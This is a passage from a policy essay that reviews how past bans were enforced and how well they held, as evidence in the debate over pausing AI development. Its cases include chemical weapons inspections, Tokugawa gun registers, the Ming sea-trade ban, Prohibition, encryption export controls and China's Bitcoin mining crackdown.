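The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so it automatically covers new poisons. It also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, have very few peaceful uses. Those in Schedules 2 and 3 have more, and industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members comply.

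The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes the rules in Britain. Firms and universities must report how much of the listed chemicals they made, used or traded in the past year, and the larger users must also report their plans for the next. Anyone who wants to make, keep or use a Schedule 1 chemical generally needs a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, for medicine or research. The whole country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals.

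A plant must also report if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons. Such a plant could be fairly easy to convert to weapons production. The department collects information from about 350 organisations a year, and no one else has anything to report.

### How an inspection runs

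The OPCW chooses a plant from these declarations and gives the government two days' notice for a Schedule 2 site or five days for most others. Officials meet the inspectors on arrival and stay with them. In India, escorts from the national authority, NACWC, go to the plant first to help its staff prepare a briefing. The inspectors then tour the plant, compare its records with what the government declared, and sometimes take samples. A visit lasts up to four days at a Schedule 2 plant and normally one day elsewhere.

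Inspectors may ask only for what they need to check the declaration and confirm that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical. The company can cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection. When inspectors test a sample, they can set their instrument to display only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, which keeps the company's recipes hidden. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements, and a commission settles disputes over leaks. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) reproduces a speech in which the OPCW's deputy head told the commission that the OPCW's checks are "intrusive" and that its secrecy rules are essential to them.

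American companies wanted more protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* reports that their concerns drove the compromises that got the treaty's implementing law through the Senate. Under that law, a company can refuse entry until the government obtains a warrant, and inspectors may not send samples abroad for analysis. These rules weaken the inspections somewhat, but they also mean that a judge must approve any inspection a company refuses.

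The OPCW completed its 3,000th industrial inspection in August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine (2015). It normally does 241 a year, but it did fewer during the pandemic and planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*, the UK government welcomed a return to 241 in 2027. The total is probably about 5,000 now.

IDSA (2013), an Indian defence institute, reported that 80 countries had declared 5,382 industrial sites. At 241 inspections a year, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 22 years, though they visit riskier sites more often. A company could probably make a small illegal batch between visits, but a government would find it much harder to run a large weapons programme through declared factories, because it would have to falsify their production records and trade figures for years.

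### Declared and undeclared weapons

The inspectors' clearest success is the destruction of the declared chemical stockpiles. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to NACWC, and OPCW inspectors verified that the countries destroyed all of it. American workers destroyed the last declared munition, in Kentucky, on 7 July 2023, as the OPCW (2023) confirmed. The United States and Russia had missed the treaty's final deadline of 2012, and nobody punished them. No outsider can give a comparable figure for the Soviet germ stocks.

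Inspectors could not say the same about weapons that governments hid. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but did not declare everything. In 2020 Syria became the first member that the OPCW's staff formally accused of using chemical weapons, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By early 2026 the OPCW (2026) had blamed Syrian forces in four reports.

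In one of the attacks, in April 2018, a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a residential building in Douma and killed about 43 people (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed sites that they linked to the weapons. Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. In 2021 the treaty's members imposed a small penalty for the gassing of civilians by suspending Syria's voting rights.

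Syria's government fell in December 2024, and the new one let inspectors see far more. They have visited more than 20 places and collected over 6,000 documents. In January 2026 they went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. OPCW members restored Syria's vote in July (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026), and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The change of government achieved more than inspectors' questions had in the previous eleven years. Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the work may now slow down because the United States has halted its funding for finding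 and destroying chemical weapons.

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of chemical weapons in 2017. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret and Russia had never declared. A local woman who came across the poison later died. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a similar agent. The OPCW confirmed what the substances were, and Western governments blamed Russia, which denies carrying out either attack.

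Russian troops in Ukraine also use tear gas and chloropicrin, which can kill in enclosed spaces, to drive soldiers out of their trenches, according to Dutch intelligence findings in IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025). Russia has not stopped, even though Western governments have expelled diplomats and imposed sanctions, and it failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council in 2023.

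### Why has nobody demanded a challenge inspection?

The treaty has a stronger tool for cases like these. Any member can demand a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, as the American Chemical Society explains, and the other country has no right to refuse. No member is known to have used this power.

A government that demands a challenge inspection must say what it suspects and where, which may reveal its intelligence sources. The inspectors may also reach the site too late, since the host can keep them out for up to 108 hours after they land. If they find nothing, the host can claim to be innocent and may demand an inspection in return. A host with something to hide might turn inspectors away despite the treaty, and the dispute would probably end up in the Security Council. In Syria, the OPCW was already investigating under other mandates, so a challenge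 inspection offered less than it might have elsewhere.

The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent by demanding a first inspection, and to specify which rights a violator would lose. The power to demand inspections may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much. The first request will look more hostile the longer governments wait to make it.

### Criminal law and Carol Bond's revenge

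The chemical treaty binds states, and each must make the banned acts a crime for people within its jurisdiction. By March 2026, 131 of the 193 members had reported laws covering all the basic measures, according to the OPCW. Another 36 had covered only some, and 26 had reported no law or sent no information. These laws are meant to apply to people in groups such as the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

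The American law copies the treaty's broad definition of a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. The law exempts peaceful uses. Offenders can go to prison for any number of years, or face the death penalty if someone dies.

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned in 2006 that her husband was the father of her closest friend's unborn child. She stole an arsenic compound from her employer and ordered another chemical on Amazon. She spread them at least 24 times on her friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend burned her thumb once and rinsed it with water. Local police took no action, but postal inspectors put up cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

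In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the chemical weapons conviction. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to take over ordinary local crimes, which the states already prosecute. He wrote that the government's reading would make parents guilty of possessing a chemical weapon if they thought of poisoning their children's goldfish with vinegar. Three justices thought the law did cover Bond, but that Congress could not use a treaty to punish such a local offence.

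Prosecutors had stretched a weapons law to cover a private quarrel, and the courts took about seven years to correct them. The case was unusual, since Roberts noted that the government could identify only a handful of other prosecutions, mostly for terrorist plots or very dangerous substances. One defendant had enough potassium cyanide to kill 450 people. Bond's case involved no treaty inspectors, and the only surveillance was cameras at the home of a woman who had asked for help. The ruling left the government free to prosecute terrorists and assassins.

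### Differences between the weapons

Inspectors are only part of the reason the chemical treaty has the better record. By 1993 many armies had less use for gas, because masks and suits protect trained soldiers and nuclear weapons are far more destructive. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet general who called chemical weapons "a secondary means of armed conflict". The Soviet Union also hid chemical work from the diplomats negotiating the treaty. Insiders revealed the secret programmes in both fields. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov exposed the Novichok programme in 1992 and was briefly jailed for it.

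Germs are also easier to hide than gas. An army needs tonnes of gas, and buying the raw materials leaves records with suppliers and customs offices. A biological programme can keep a few frozen vials, grow a large stock within weeks and then sterilise the tanks. Even with inspectors, the biological treaty might therefore have failed to stop the Soviet programme. Sellström, who worked as a UN inspector in Iraq and Syria, warns in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that much illicit activity is difficult to detect.

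UN inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq then admitted it had made biological weapons. But the inspectors had the same sweeping powers as the nuclear inspectors in Iraq, which few governments would accept in peacetime.

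## Which bans were enforced harshly, and did harshness work?

Treaty inspectors mostly deal with governments, factories and laboratories. Some other bans have covered things that ordinary people owned, drank or did for a living, and rulers enforced several of them with death sentences. These bans are critics' best evidence against an AI pause.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's supposed return to the sword is probably the most famous story of a country giving up a useful technology. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them widely. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese stopped using guns for over 200 years after 1637. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1867, gathered the gunsmiths in one town and let them fill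 only government-approved orders. Kirkus Reviews described the episode as "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that American supporters of gun control treat Japan's policy as a model. David Kopel, who campaigns for gun rights, replies that the policy worked only because Japan was an isolated island under a totalitarian dictatorship. Critics of an AI pause make a similar argument.

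But the Japanese did not give up their guns. Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s, and Enomoto collects figures from their work. The lord of Kumamoto counted 1,630 firearms among the villagers in parts of his domain in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. He also ordered villagers to carry short swords and penalised those who did not. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell 2009) explains that for much of the period people regarded guns as farm tools for frightening or killing the animals that ate their crops.

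The system was closer to licensing than to a ban. Each domain kept a register of guns, and the villages decided who could use them. One village refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish and gave the gun to someone they trusted. Villagers sealed guns that nobody was using.

A decree of 1610 set death as the punishment for everyone in a village whose people used guns, spears or bows to fight over land or water. Records show well-armed villages holding back from fights because they feared the government's response. This authoritarian enforcement seems to have worked, although Enomoto also credits the rulers with settling disputes that villages had once fought over. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other.

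Perrin may have been partly right about gun manufacturing. lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), a blog essay, quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the shoguns deliberately ended the making and improvement of guns. Other historians think demand simply fell once the civil wars ended. Either way, no foreign rival seriously threatened the shoguns until the nineteenth century, an advantage few governments share.

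Japan's strict modern gun laws date from 1945, when the American-led occupation ordered the government to disarm the population. Police inspected homes, and in some areas foreign troops searched them too. Rumours spread that anyone caught with a weapon would face a court martial. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had taken about 900,000 Japanese swords and 780,000 rifles (nearly half of the rifles were for hunting). The Japanese could not vote the occupiers out, so this too was authoritarian enforcement. It worked, and elected governments have kept the general ban on civilian guns since independence in 1952, using ordinary police and courts.

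### Ming China's ban on private seafaring

In 1371 the first Ming emperor, Hongwu, banned private trade by sea and told people on the coast to stay ashore, mainly to deprive pirates of partners and victims. According to *Isolation, Neglect, and Decay* (2019), he extended the ban to fishing off two provinces in 1381 and ordered the people of Haitan Island to move inland in 1387. Foreign trade was allowed only through official missions, which brought tribute to the emperor and received gifts and trading rights in return. The ban also made money for the court. Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, argues that a later emperor enforced it strictly partly because it protected his monopoly on overseas trade.

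Pirate raids declined at first. Zurndorfer (2023), in *Human Trafficking and Piracy in Early Modern East Asia*, attributes much of the decline to a legal alternative. In 1372 Hongwu allowed the Ryukyu kingdom, a chain of islands between Taiwan and Japan, to trade with China. He expected pirates to make more money by bringing Japanese sulphur and horses to the islands than by raiding the coast. The arrangement worked for several decades, until the Ming court decided the Ryukyu missions cost too much. Smuggling then grew, and by the 1520s Chinese, Japanese and Portuguese traders had an illegal market on Shuangyu island, near the port of Ningbo.

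In the late 1540s the court sent an official, Zhu Wan, to suppress the trade. He destroyed Shuangyu, but wealthy coastal families who profited from the smuggling turned opinion against him. He lost support and killed himself. In 1550 the court prescribed death for anyone who built large ships and sold them to foreigners, or who exported silk, coins or weapons.

Piracy became much worse while Ming China strictly enforced its trade ban from 1550 to 1567. In *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, Kung and Ma (2014) compared coastal prefectures in this period, using each one's suitability for making silk to estimate how much trade it could lose. They found that the rise in pirate attacks was 1.3 times greater in the prefectures better suited to silk. These prefectures were presumably richer and more tempting to rob, but they had been richer before 1550 too, so wealth alone does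 not easily explain the change. The career of the merchant Wang Zhi fits the finding. According to *The Golden Age of the Wakō*, he turned to piracy after enforcement ruined his business, and came to lead a fleet rumoured to include 100,000 men.

Some of the officials responsible for enforcing the ban broke it. Wang Bo, whose job was to watch the coast of Guangdong province, let Portuguese merchants trade at Guangzhou in return for a 20 per cent duty and 500 taels of silver a year for the serving officer. He advised them to pretend to be envoys from Siam so that the court in Beijing would not interfere.

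The Ming court legalised much of the private sea trade in 1567. Most historians regard this as a surrender to the coastal population, but Lim, in *From Haijin to Kaihai*, argues that the court had been moving gradually towards limited trade. Either way, the death penalty did not stop a trade that made so many people rich, including those meant to suppress it.

### Prohibition in the United States

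The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks from January 1920, but not drinking them. There were no published figures for illegal sales, so Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) estimated consumption from deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness.

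Drinking fell at first to an estimated 30 per cent of its level before Prohibition, then climbed back to between 60 and 70 per cent over the next several years. It stayed about the same just after repeal in 1933 and took roughly another decade to return to its earlier level. These estimates are rough because they rely on cirrhosis, which takes years to develop, and on arrests, which depend on the police as well as on drinkers. They suggest that Prohibition cut drinking by at least 30 per cent, which is a large effect for any law. But drinking did not jump when Prohibition ended, as it should have if the law had still been holding people back. The Depression may partly explain this, since many people could not afford to drink more.

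Enforcement of Prohibition became harsher as the ban weakened. Federal agents made about 34,000 arrests in 1921 and 67,000 in 1929. In 1928 Michigan sentenced Etta Mae Miller, a mother of ten, to life in prison for selling liquor because it was her fourth offence. The state later released her. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed police to search cars without a warrant if they had good reason to suspect smuggling, and in 1928 it allowed them to tap telephones without one. The Court did not reverse the telephone decision until 1967, and the decision on cars is still law.

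The government also made manufacturers add poison to industrial alcohol so that nobody would drink it. Bootleggers stole the alcohol and tried to purify it, often badly. Officials knew this, yet from 1927 they required stronger poisons. The science writer Deborah Blum cites estimates that the poison killed at least 10,000 people, though nobody kept a reliable count. Gangs also killed one another over territory. The recorded murder rate rose to a peak in 1933, partly because states with high murder rates joined the national statistics.

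Prohibition was severe, but Americans kept their jury trials and elections. Juries in some cities regularly refused to convict, New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923, and in 1933 the country amended the Constitution again to end the ban. This supports a reader's claim to Matthew Barnett that people would sooner give up a pause than accept totalitarianism. It also shows that a democracy can wiretap its citizens and poison some of them before it repeals a ban.

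### The scale of drug policing

Drug bans have lasted much longer and involve far more policing. American police made nearly 1.6 million drug arrests in 2019, most for possession. A year's supply of many drugs fits in a pocket, and neither buyer nor seller has a reason to call the police, so officers rely on searches, informers and undercover purchases. Even so, the United Nations estimated that 316 million people worldwide used an illegal drug in 2023.

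Extreme violence has not reliably helped to enforce bans. In the Philippines, police acknowledged killing more than 6,000 people in President Rodrigo Duterte's campaign against drugs between 2016 and 2022, and human rights groups think the true toll was several times higher. Dealers kept selling methamphetamine throughout the campaign.

The Chinese Communist Party's campaign against opium is a much better example for the critics. China had perhaps 20 million opium users when the party took power in 1949. Officials burned poppy fields, made farmers grow food instead, and organised neighbours to denounce dealers and supervise addicts. In 1952, according to the historian Zhou Yongming, the police arrested about 82,000 people and the state executed 880. Opium largely disappeared from the mainland for about three decades, but drugs returned in the 1980s as China opened its borders and loosened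 its control over daily life. The party already closely supervised most of the population for other reasons, so it needed few new institutions to enforce the ban.

### American export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, called a key, can read it. Until the 1990s American law classed strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. The government wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so from 1992 it readily approved mass-market software only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits long.

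A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used spare time on about 120 workstations and two larger computers to try the possible keys to a message encrypted by the 40-bit export version of Netscape, then the leading web browser. He found the key in eight days. Finding a 128-bit key, which Netscape offered to Americans, by the same method would have been far beyond any computer of the time.

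The controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called PGP that let anyone encrypt email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters meanwhile printed the program's source code as a book. Books were exempt from the controls, so volunteers overseas could legally buy it and scan the code back into a computer. The State Department similarly allowed Phil Karn, an engineer, to export a textbook on cryptography but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

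Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because it had told him he needed an arms licence to publish an encryption method he had devised. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999 by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the constitutional protection of speech covers source code because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. It also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no prompt review by a judge. The dissenting judge thought that code was mainly a way of controlling a machine. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, that source code is protected speech, but said the government may still regulate what the code does if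 it has strong enough reasons. The Supreme Court has never settled the question, nor has it ruled on the secrecy law for nuclear weapons.

The government loosened the controls partly because of the courts, but also because online shopping needed strong encryption and American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000, the government let companies sell strong encryption to most private customers abroad after a single technical review, and let programmers post open source code online if they notified officials.

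The penalties in these cases were light, and the controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for several years. The controls failed mainly because programs are easy to copy and foreigners could write their own. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

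### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Of these bans, China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the closest to policing computation itself. Computers mine Bitcoin by racing to guess a number that lets them add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger, and the winner earns new coins. The industry measures computing power in guesses per second, and one exahash is a billion billion guesses. In May 2021 China's government announced a crackdown, citing financial risk and wasted energy. Morris (2022) reports in Fortune that the government called the industry "extremely harmful" to its goal of carbon neutrality.

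China had about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining power in 2019 and 44 per cent in May 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) found that China's reported share fell to practically zero in July and August, then rose to 22 per cent in September. Nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The centre gets its location data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, and it thinks many Chinese miners kept working and hid their location by routing their connections through other countries.

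The ban did stop much of the Bitcoin mining in China, but it caused hardly any lasting reduction worldwide. The computing power of the whole Bitcoin network, a measure that does not depend on where miners say they are, fell to a low of 57 exahashes a second on 27 June 2021. By December it had recovered to 194, almost its earlier level, because miners had moved their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere.

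Officials searched for cryptocurrency mines mainly by looking for unusual electricity use and internet traffic. Sichuan province told its power companies to find and cut off 26 suspected mines within days. Inner Mongolia set up a hotline for informants. In Jiangsu, regulators traced about 4,500 internet addresses connected with mining, and roughly a fifth belonged to public bodies such as universities. Some provinces charged miners more for electricity. Most owners risked losing their power supply and machines, but Xiao Yi, a senior official in Jiangxi province who had supported a mining company, received a life sentence in 2023 for taking bribes and abusing his power.

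Miners who stayed split their work among small, scattered sites and often used off-grid electricity. They could spread out because each mining machine works independently, whereas the chips that train a frontier AI model must exchange data constantly.

Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share of global hashrate at 14.1 per cent in late 2025, third in the world. The data company CryptoQuant, quoted by Unlock Blockchain, estimated 15 to 20 per cent. The latest estimate, from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), is 12.2 per cent, or about 115 exahashes a second. Philpot also reports that enforcement in the western region of Xinjiang is still shrinking the illegal industry. Before the ban, China's 44 per cent share of a network of roughly 200 exahashes a second would have been about 88. Illegal miners in China therefore probably do more computing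 today than the legal industry did, although newer machines need much less electricity for each guess.

Miners returned to China because mining was profitable. According to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban*, Bitcoin's price rose strongly until October 2025, and Xinjiang produces cheap electricity that it cannot send to other provinces. AMBCrypto quotes a Reuters report that some local governments short of cash had built too many data centres and had spare computing power. Although the central government wanted mining to stop, local officials with unsold electricity and empty buildings had good reason not to enforce the ban strictly.

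The government also left the supply of mining machines alone for years. A few companies, most of them founded in China, make nearly all the world's mining machines. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* reports that one of them, Canaan, earned 2.8 per cent of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3 per cent in 2024. In February 2026 eight government bodies issued a notice that, according to ChainCatcher, forbids manufacturers to sell mining machines in China. Whale Alert's *China expands virtual-currency ban* (2026) adds that officials are now looking for mines disguised as ordinary data centres. China's mining power has since fallen slightly, but so has the rest of the world's, because Bitcoin's price has roughly halved from its peak.

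China used less than its full power to stop people running forbidden computers. It mostly closed sites and cut off electricity, and until 2026 it let the manufacturers supply the people it was trying to shut down. A critic could fairly say that if China cannot stop them, no democracy will, but China's experience is better evidence that people evade a half-enforced ban than that full enforcement would need a police state.

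### When severe penalties worked

Criminologists have long found that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence, as Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of the research. Most of these bans fit that finding. Japanese villagers knew that the domain had a list of their guns. Chinese opium dealers in 1952 lived among neighbours who were under pressure to report them. A silk smuggler in 1550 faced execution in theory, but he might be in business with the officer watching the coast.

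The occupation of Japan and the opium campaign are the strongest evidence for the critics, because in both cases the authorities made people in millions of homes give up things they wanted to keep. But people already had those things when the bans began. A government that acts before a technology has spread does not face the same task, although it may if it waits too long.

Harsh enforcement also worked better when people had an alternative to what was banned. Tokugawa villagers could still shoot boar and take their quarrels to a court, and the early Ming ban held while pirates could earn a living through the Ryukyu trade. American drinkers had no legal substitute for liquor. In 1929 Congress raised the maximum sentence for a first offence of selling it from six months to five years, and by Miron and Zwiebel's estimates people kept drinking about as much as before.

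## What separates the mild cases from the harsh ones?

The restraints described so far range from a seven-month pause that biologists kept on their own to a campaign against opium in which China executed 880 people. The table compares 24 of them on the five questions about enforcement and shows whether each held and for how long.

| Case | Whom did enforcers watch? | Heaviest penalty | Limits on research or speech? | Courts or a vote? | Force against states? | Did it hold? |
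|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Laboratories with federal grants | Lost grants | Yes | Yes | No | Yes: seven-month pause, then rules that soon loosened |
| Human cloning, 1997 | Clinics and laboratories, on suspicion | Prison in some countries | Yes | In democracies | No | Yes, 29 years so far |
| Heritable gene editing | Clinics and laboratories, on suspicion | Prison | Yes | In democracies | No | One known breach, in 2018 |
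| Gain-of-function pauses, 2012 and 2014 | Nobody, then grant holders | Lost grants | Yes | Yes | No | About one year and three years; one disputed case |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody | Lost reputation | Yes | No law to challenge | No | Too early to tell |
| Geoengineering | Nobody | Lost reputation | Yes | No specific ban | No | Mostly, about 50 years |
| American reactors | Power companies | Lost licence | No | Yes | No | No new permits for 34 years |
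| German reactors, 2011 | Four power companies | Lost licence, with compensation | No | Yes | No | Yes, 15 years so far |
| Supersonic flight over the US, 1973 | Airlines | Lost certificate | No | Yes | No | Yes, about 52 years |
| CFCs, 1987 | Chemical makers, importers | Prison | No | In democracies | No, but trade bans | Mostly, 30 years in rich countries |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | Nuclear sites | Killing of scientists | Yes | Not for those killed | Yes | Mostly, 56 years |
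| American nuclear secrecy, 1946 | Cleared staff, publishers | Life in prison; death for spies | Yes | Yes | No | No, the Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949 |
| Nuclear test pause, 1958 | Nobody | Rivals test too | No | States could leave | No | Almost three years |
| Ban on tests in the air, 1963 | Tests, from abroad | Rivals test too | No | States could leave | No | Yes among members, 63 years |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Nobody | Complaint to the UN | No | States could leave | In Iraq | No, a huge Soviet programme |
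| Chemical weapons, 1997 | Chemical plants | Prison; sanctions on states | No | In democracies | In Syria | Mostly, 29 years |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Villages, through registers | Death for armed fights | No | No | No | Largely, for most of the period |
| Weapons in occupied Japan, 1945 | Homes | Rumoured court martial | No | Not until 1952 | Occupation | Yes, later under ordinary law |
| Ming private sea trade, 1371 | People on the coast | Death | No | No | No | At first; mostly repealed after 196 years |
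| Alcohol in the US, 1920 | Sellers, later cars and telephones | Life in prison | No | Yes | No | Partly, 13 years |
| Illegal drugs | Buyers and sellers | Police killings in the Philippines | No | Varies | No | No, despite many decades |
| Opium in China, 1949 | Whole neighbourhoods | Death | No | No | No | Yes, about three decades |
| American encryption exports | Exporters, publishers | Refused licence, investigation | Yes | Yes | No | No, several years' delay |
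| Bitcoin mining in China, 2021 | Electricity use, internet traffic | Lost power and machines | No | No | No | Partly |

Enforcement was authoritarian, at least in part, in six of these cases: the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, the Philippine drug killings, the two Japanese disarmaments, the Ming sea ban and the opium campaign. In the last four, the rulers already governed without elections or independent courts, so the harshness may have come more from the kind of government than from anything about guns, ships or opium. Prohibition is a useful check because a democracy enforced it severely and then voted to end it.

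Seven features might explain the differences. The 24 cases can show where an explanation fails, but not how much each feature matters by itself, because the features tend to occur together (reactors, for example, are few, conspicuous and dependent on scarce fuel).

### How many people could break the rule?

The number of people or organisations capable of the restricted activity explains harshness towards ordinary people better than any other feature. German officials had seventeen reactors to watch, and Chinese inspectors could sit in all 16 plants that made the raw material for CFC-11. Police searched homes and cars when a great many people had the forbidden item. When many people are capable, controls can also fail without harsh enforcement, as American encryption controls did. Thousands of programmers could write the software, and the government did not search their homes. Cloning fits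 this pattern badly, since fertility clinics in many countries have some of the necessary skills and nobody watches them closely.

The number of states involved also matters. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to restrict weapons from ancient India to the present and found that the United States and the Soviet Union could keep treaties with very complicated rules partly because only two parties had to agree. By contrast, 164 countries have joined the ban on antipersonnel land mines, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Having few capable states does not guarantee restraint or peace, though. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons treaty by itself, and governments have gone to war partly to keep the number of nuclear states small.

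### Why governments refuse inspectors

The visibility of violations explains much of the difference between mild and harsh enforcement. People on the ground hear a sonic boom, and sensors abroad detect fallout from a nuclear test, so a few officials can enforce those bans without entering anyone's property. A germ laboratory is much easier to hide. But cloning is also easy to hide, and people have refrained from it anyway. Detecting a violation also doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop it. Ming officials took a share of the smuggling, and inspectors blamed Syria for gas attacks but could not stop them.

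Governments seldom accept inspections, even though they are the obvious answer to hidden activity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) identifies over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two other major agreements with such requirements since the Second World War: the chemical weapons treaty and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that was later abandoned.

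Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states. State B might arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent it. In each period B can pay a cost *k* to try, and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and A can offer B up to the whole saving, *S*, as a reward for complying. A deal without inspectors is possible if

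δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*G* is what B would gain by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is exposed, which happens if B succeeds or if A catches a failed attempt. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. For example, if λ is 0.1, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of exposure in one period from 28 to 82 per cent.

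B can raise τ by letting inspectors in. If they learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible in this model, however tempting the weapon. But inspectors may also learn where B's bases are and how weak its army is. At some level of openness, A would do better to attack with that knowledge than to keep the deal. A deal therefore needs inspections thorough enough to reassure A but limited enough to protect B, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

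Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might have revealed its military weakness, while France would not trust Germany without them. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could observe in the shipyards. The arms races in which Coe and Vaynman found the problem, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The problem is therefore important, but it did not necessarily cause all of that arming, because governments had other reasons to arm as well.

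In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate 24 military technologies to find which make the problem worst. They consider how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many other secrets. Technologies with both traits fall in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

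They put five technologies in this category: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and satellites and other spacecraft since 1970. Governments reached hardly any agreements to limit them, and the main exception, the biological weapons treaty, has no inspections. Spacecraft moved into the category over time. Early satellites did few jobs and were easy to tell apart, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one, and armies and companies relied on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

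Nuclear technology is different because it has few uses. An enrichment plant can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors must go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about reactors, but did not mention any wider military danger. Chemicals fall in between. Armies used gas for a narrow purpose, but the chemical industry is enormous, which helps explain why companies fought to limit what inspectors could see.

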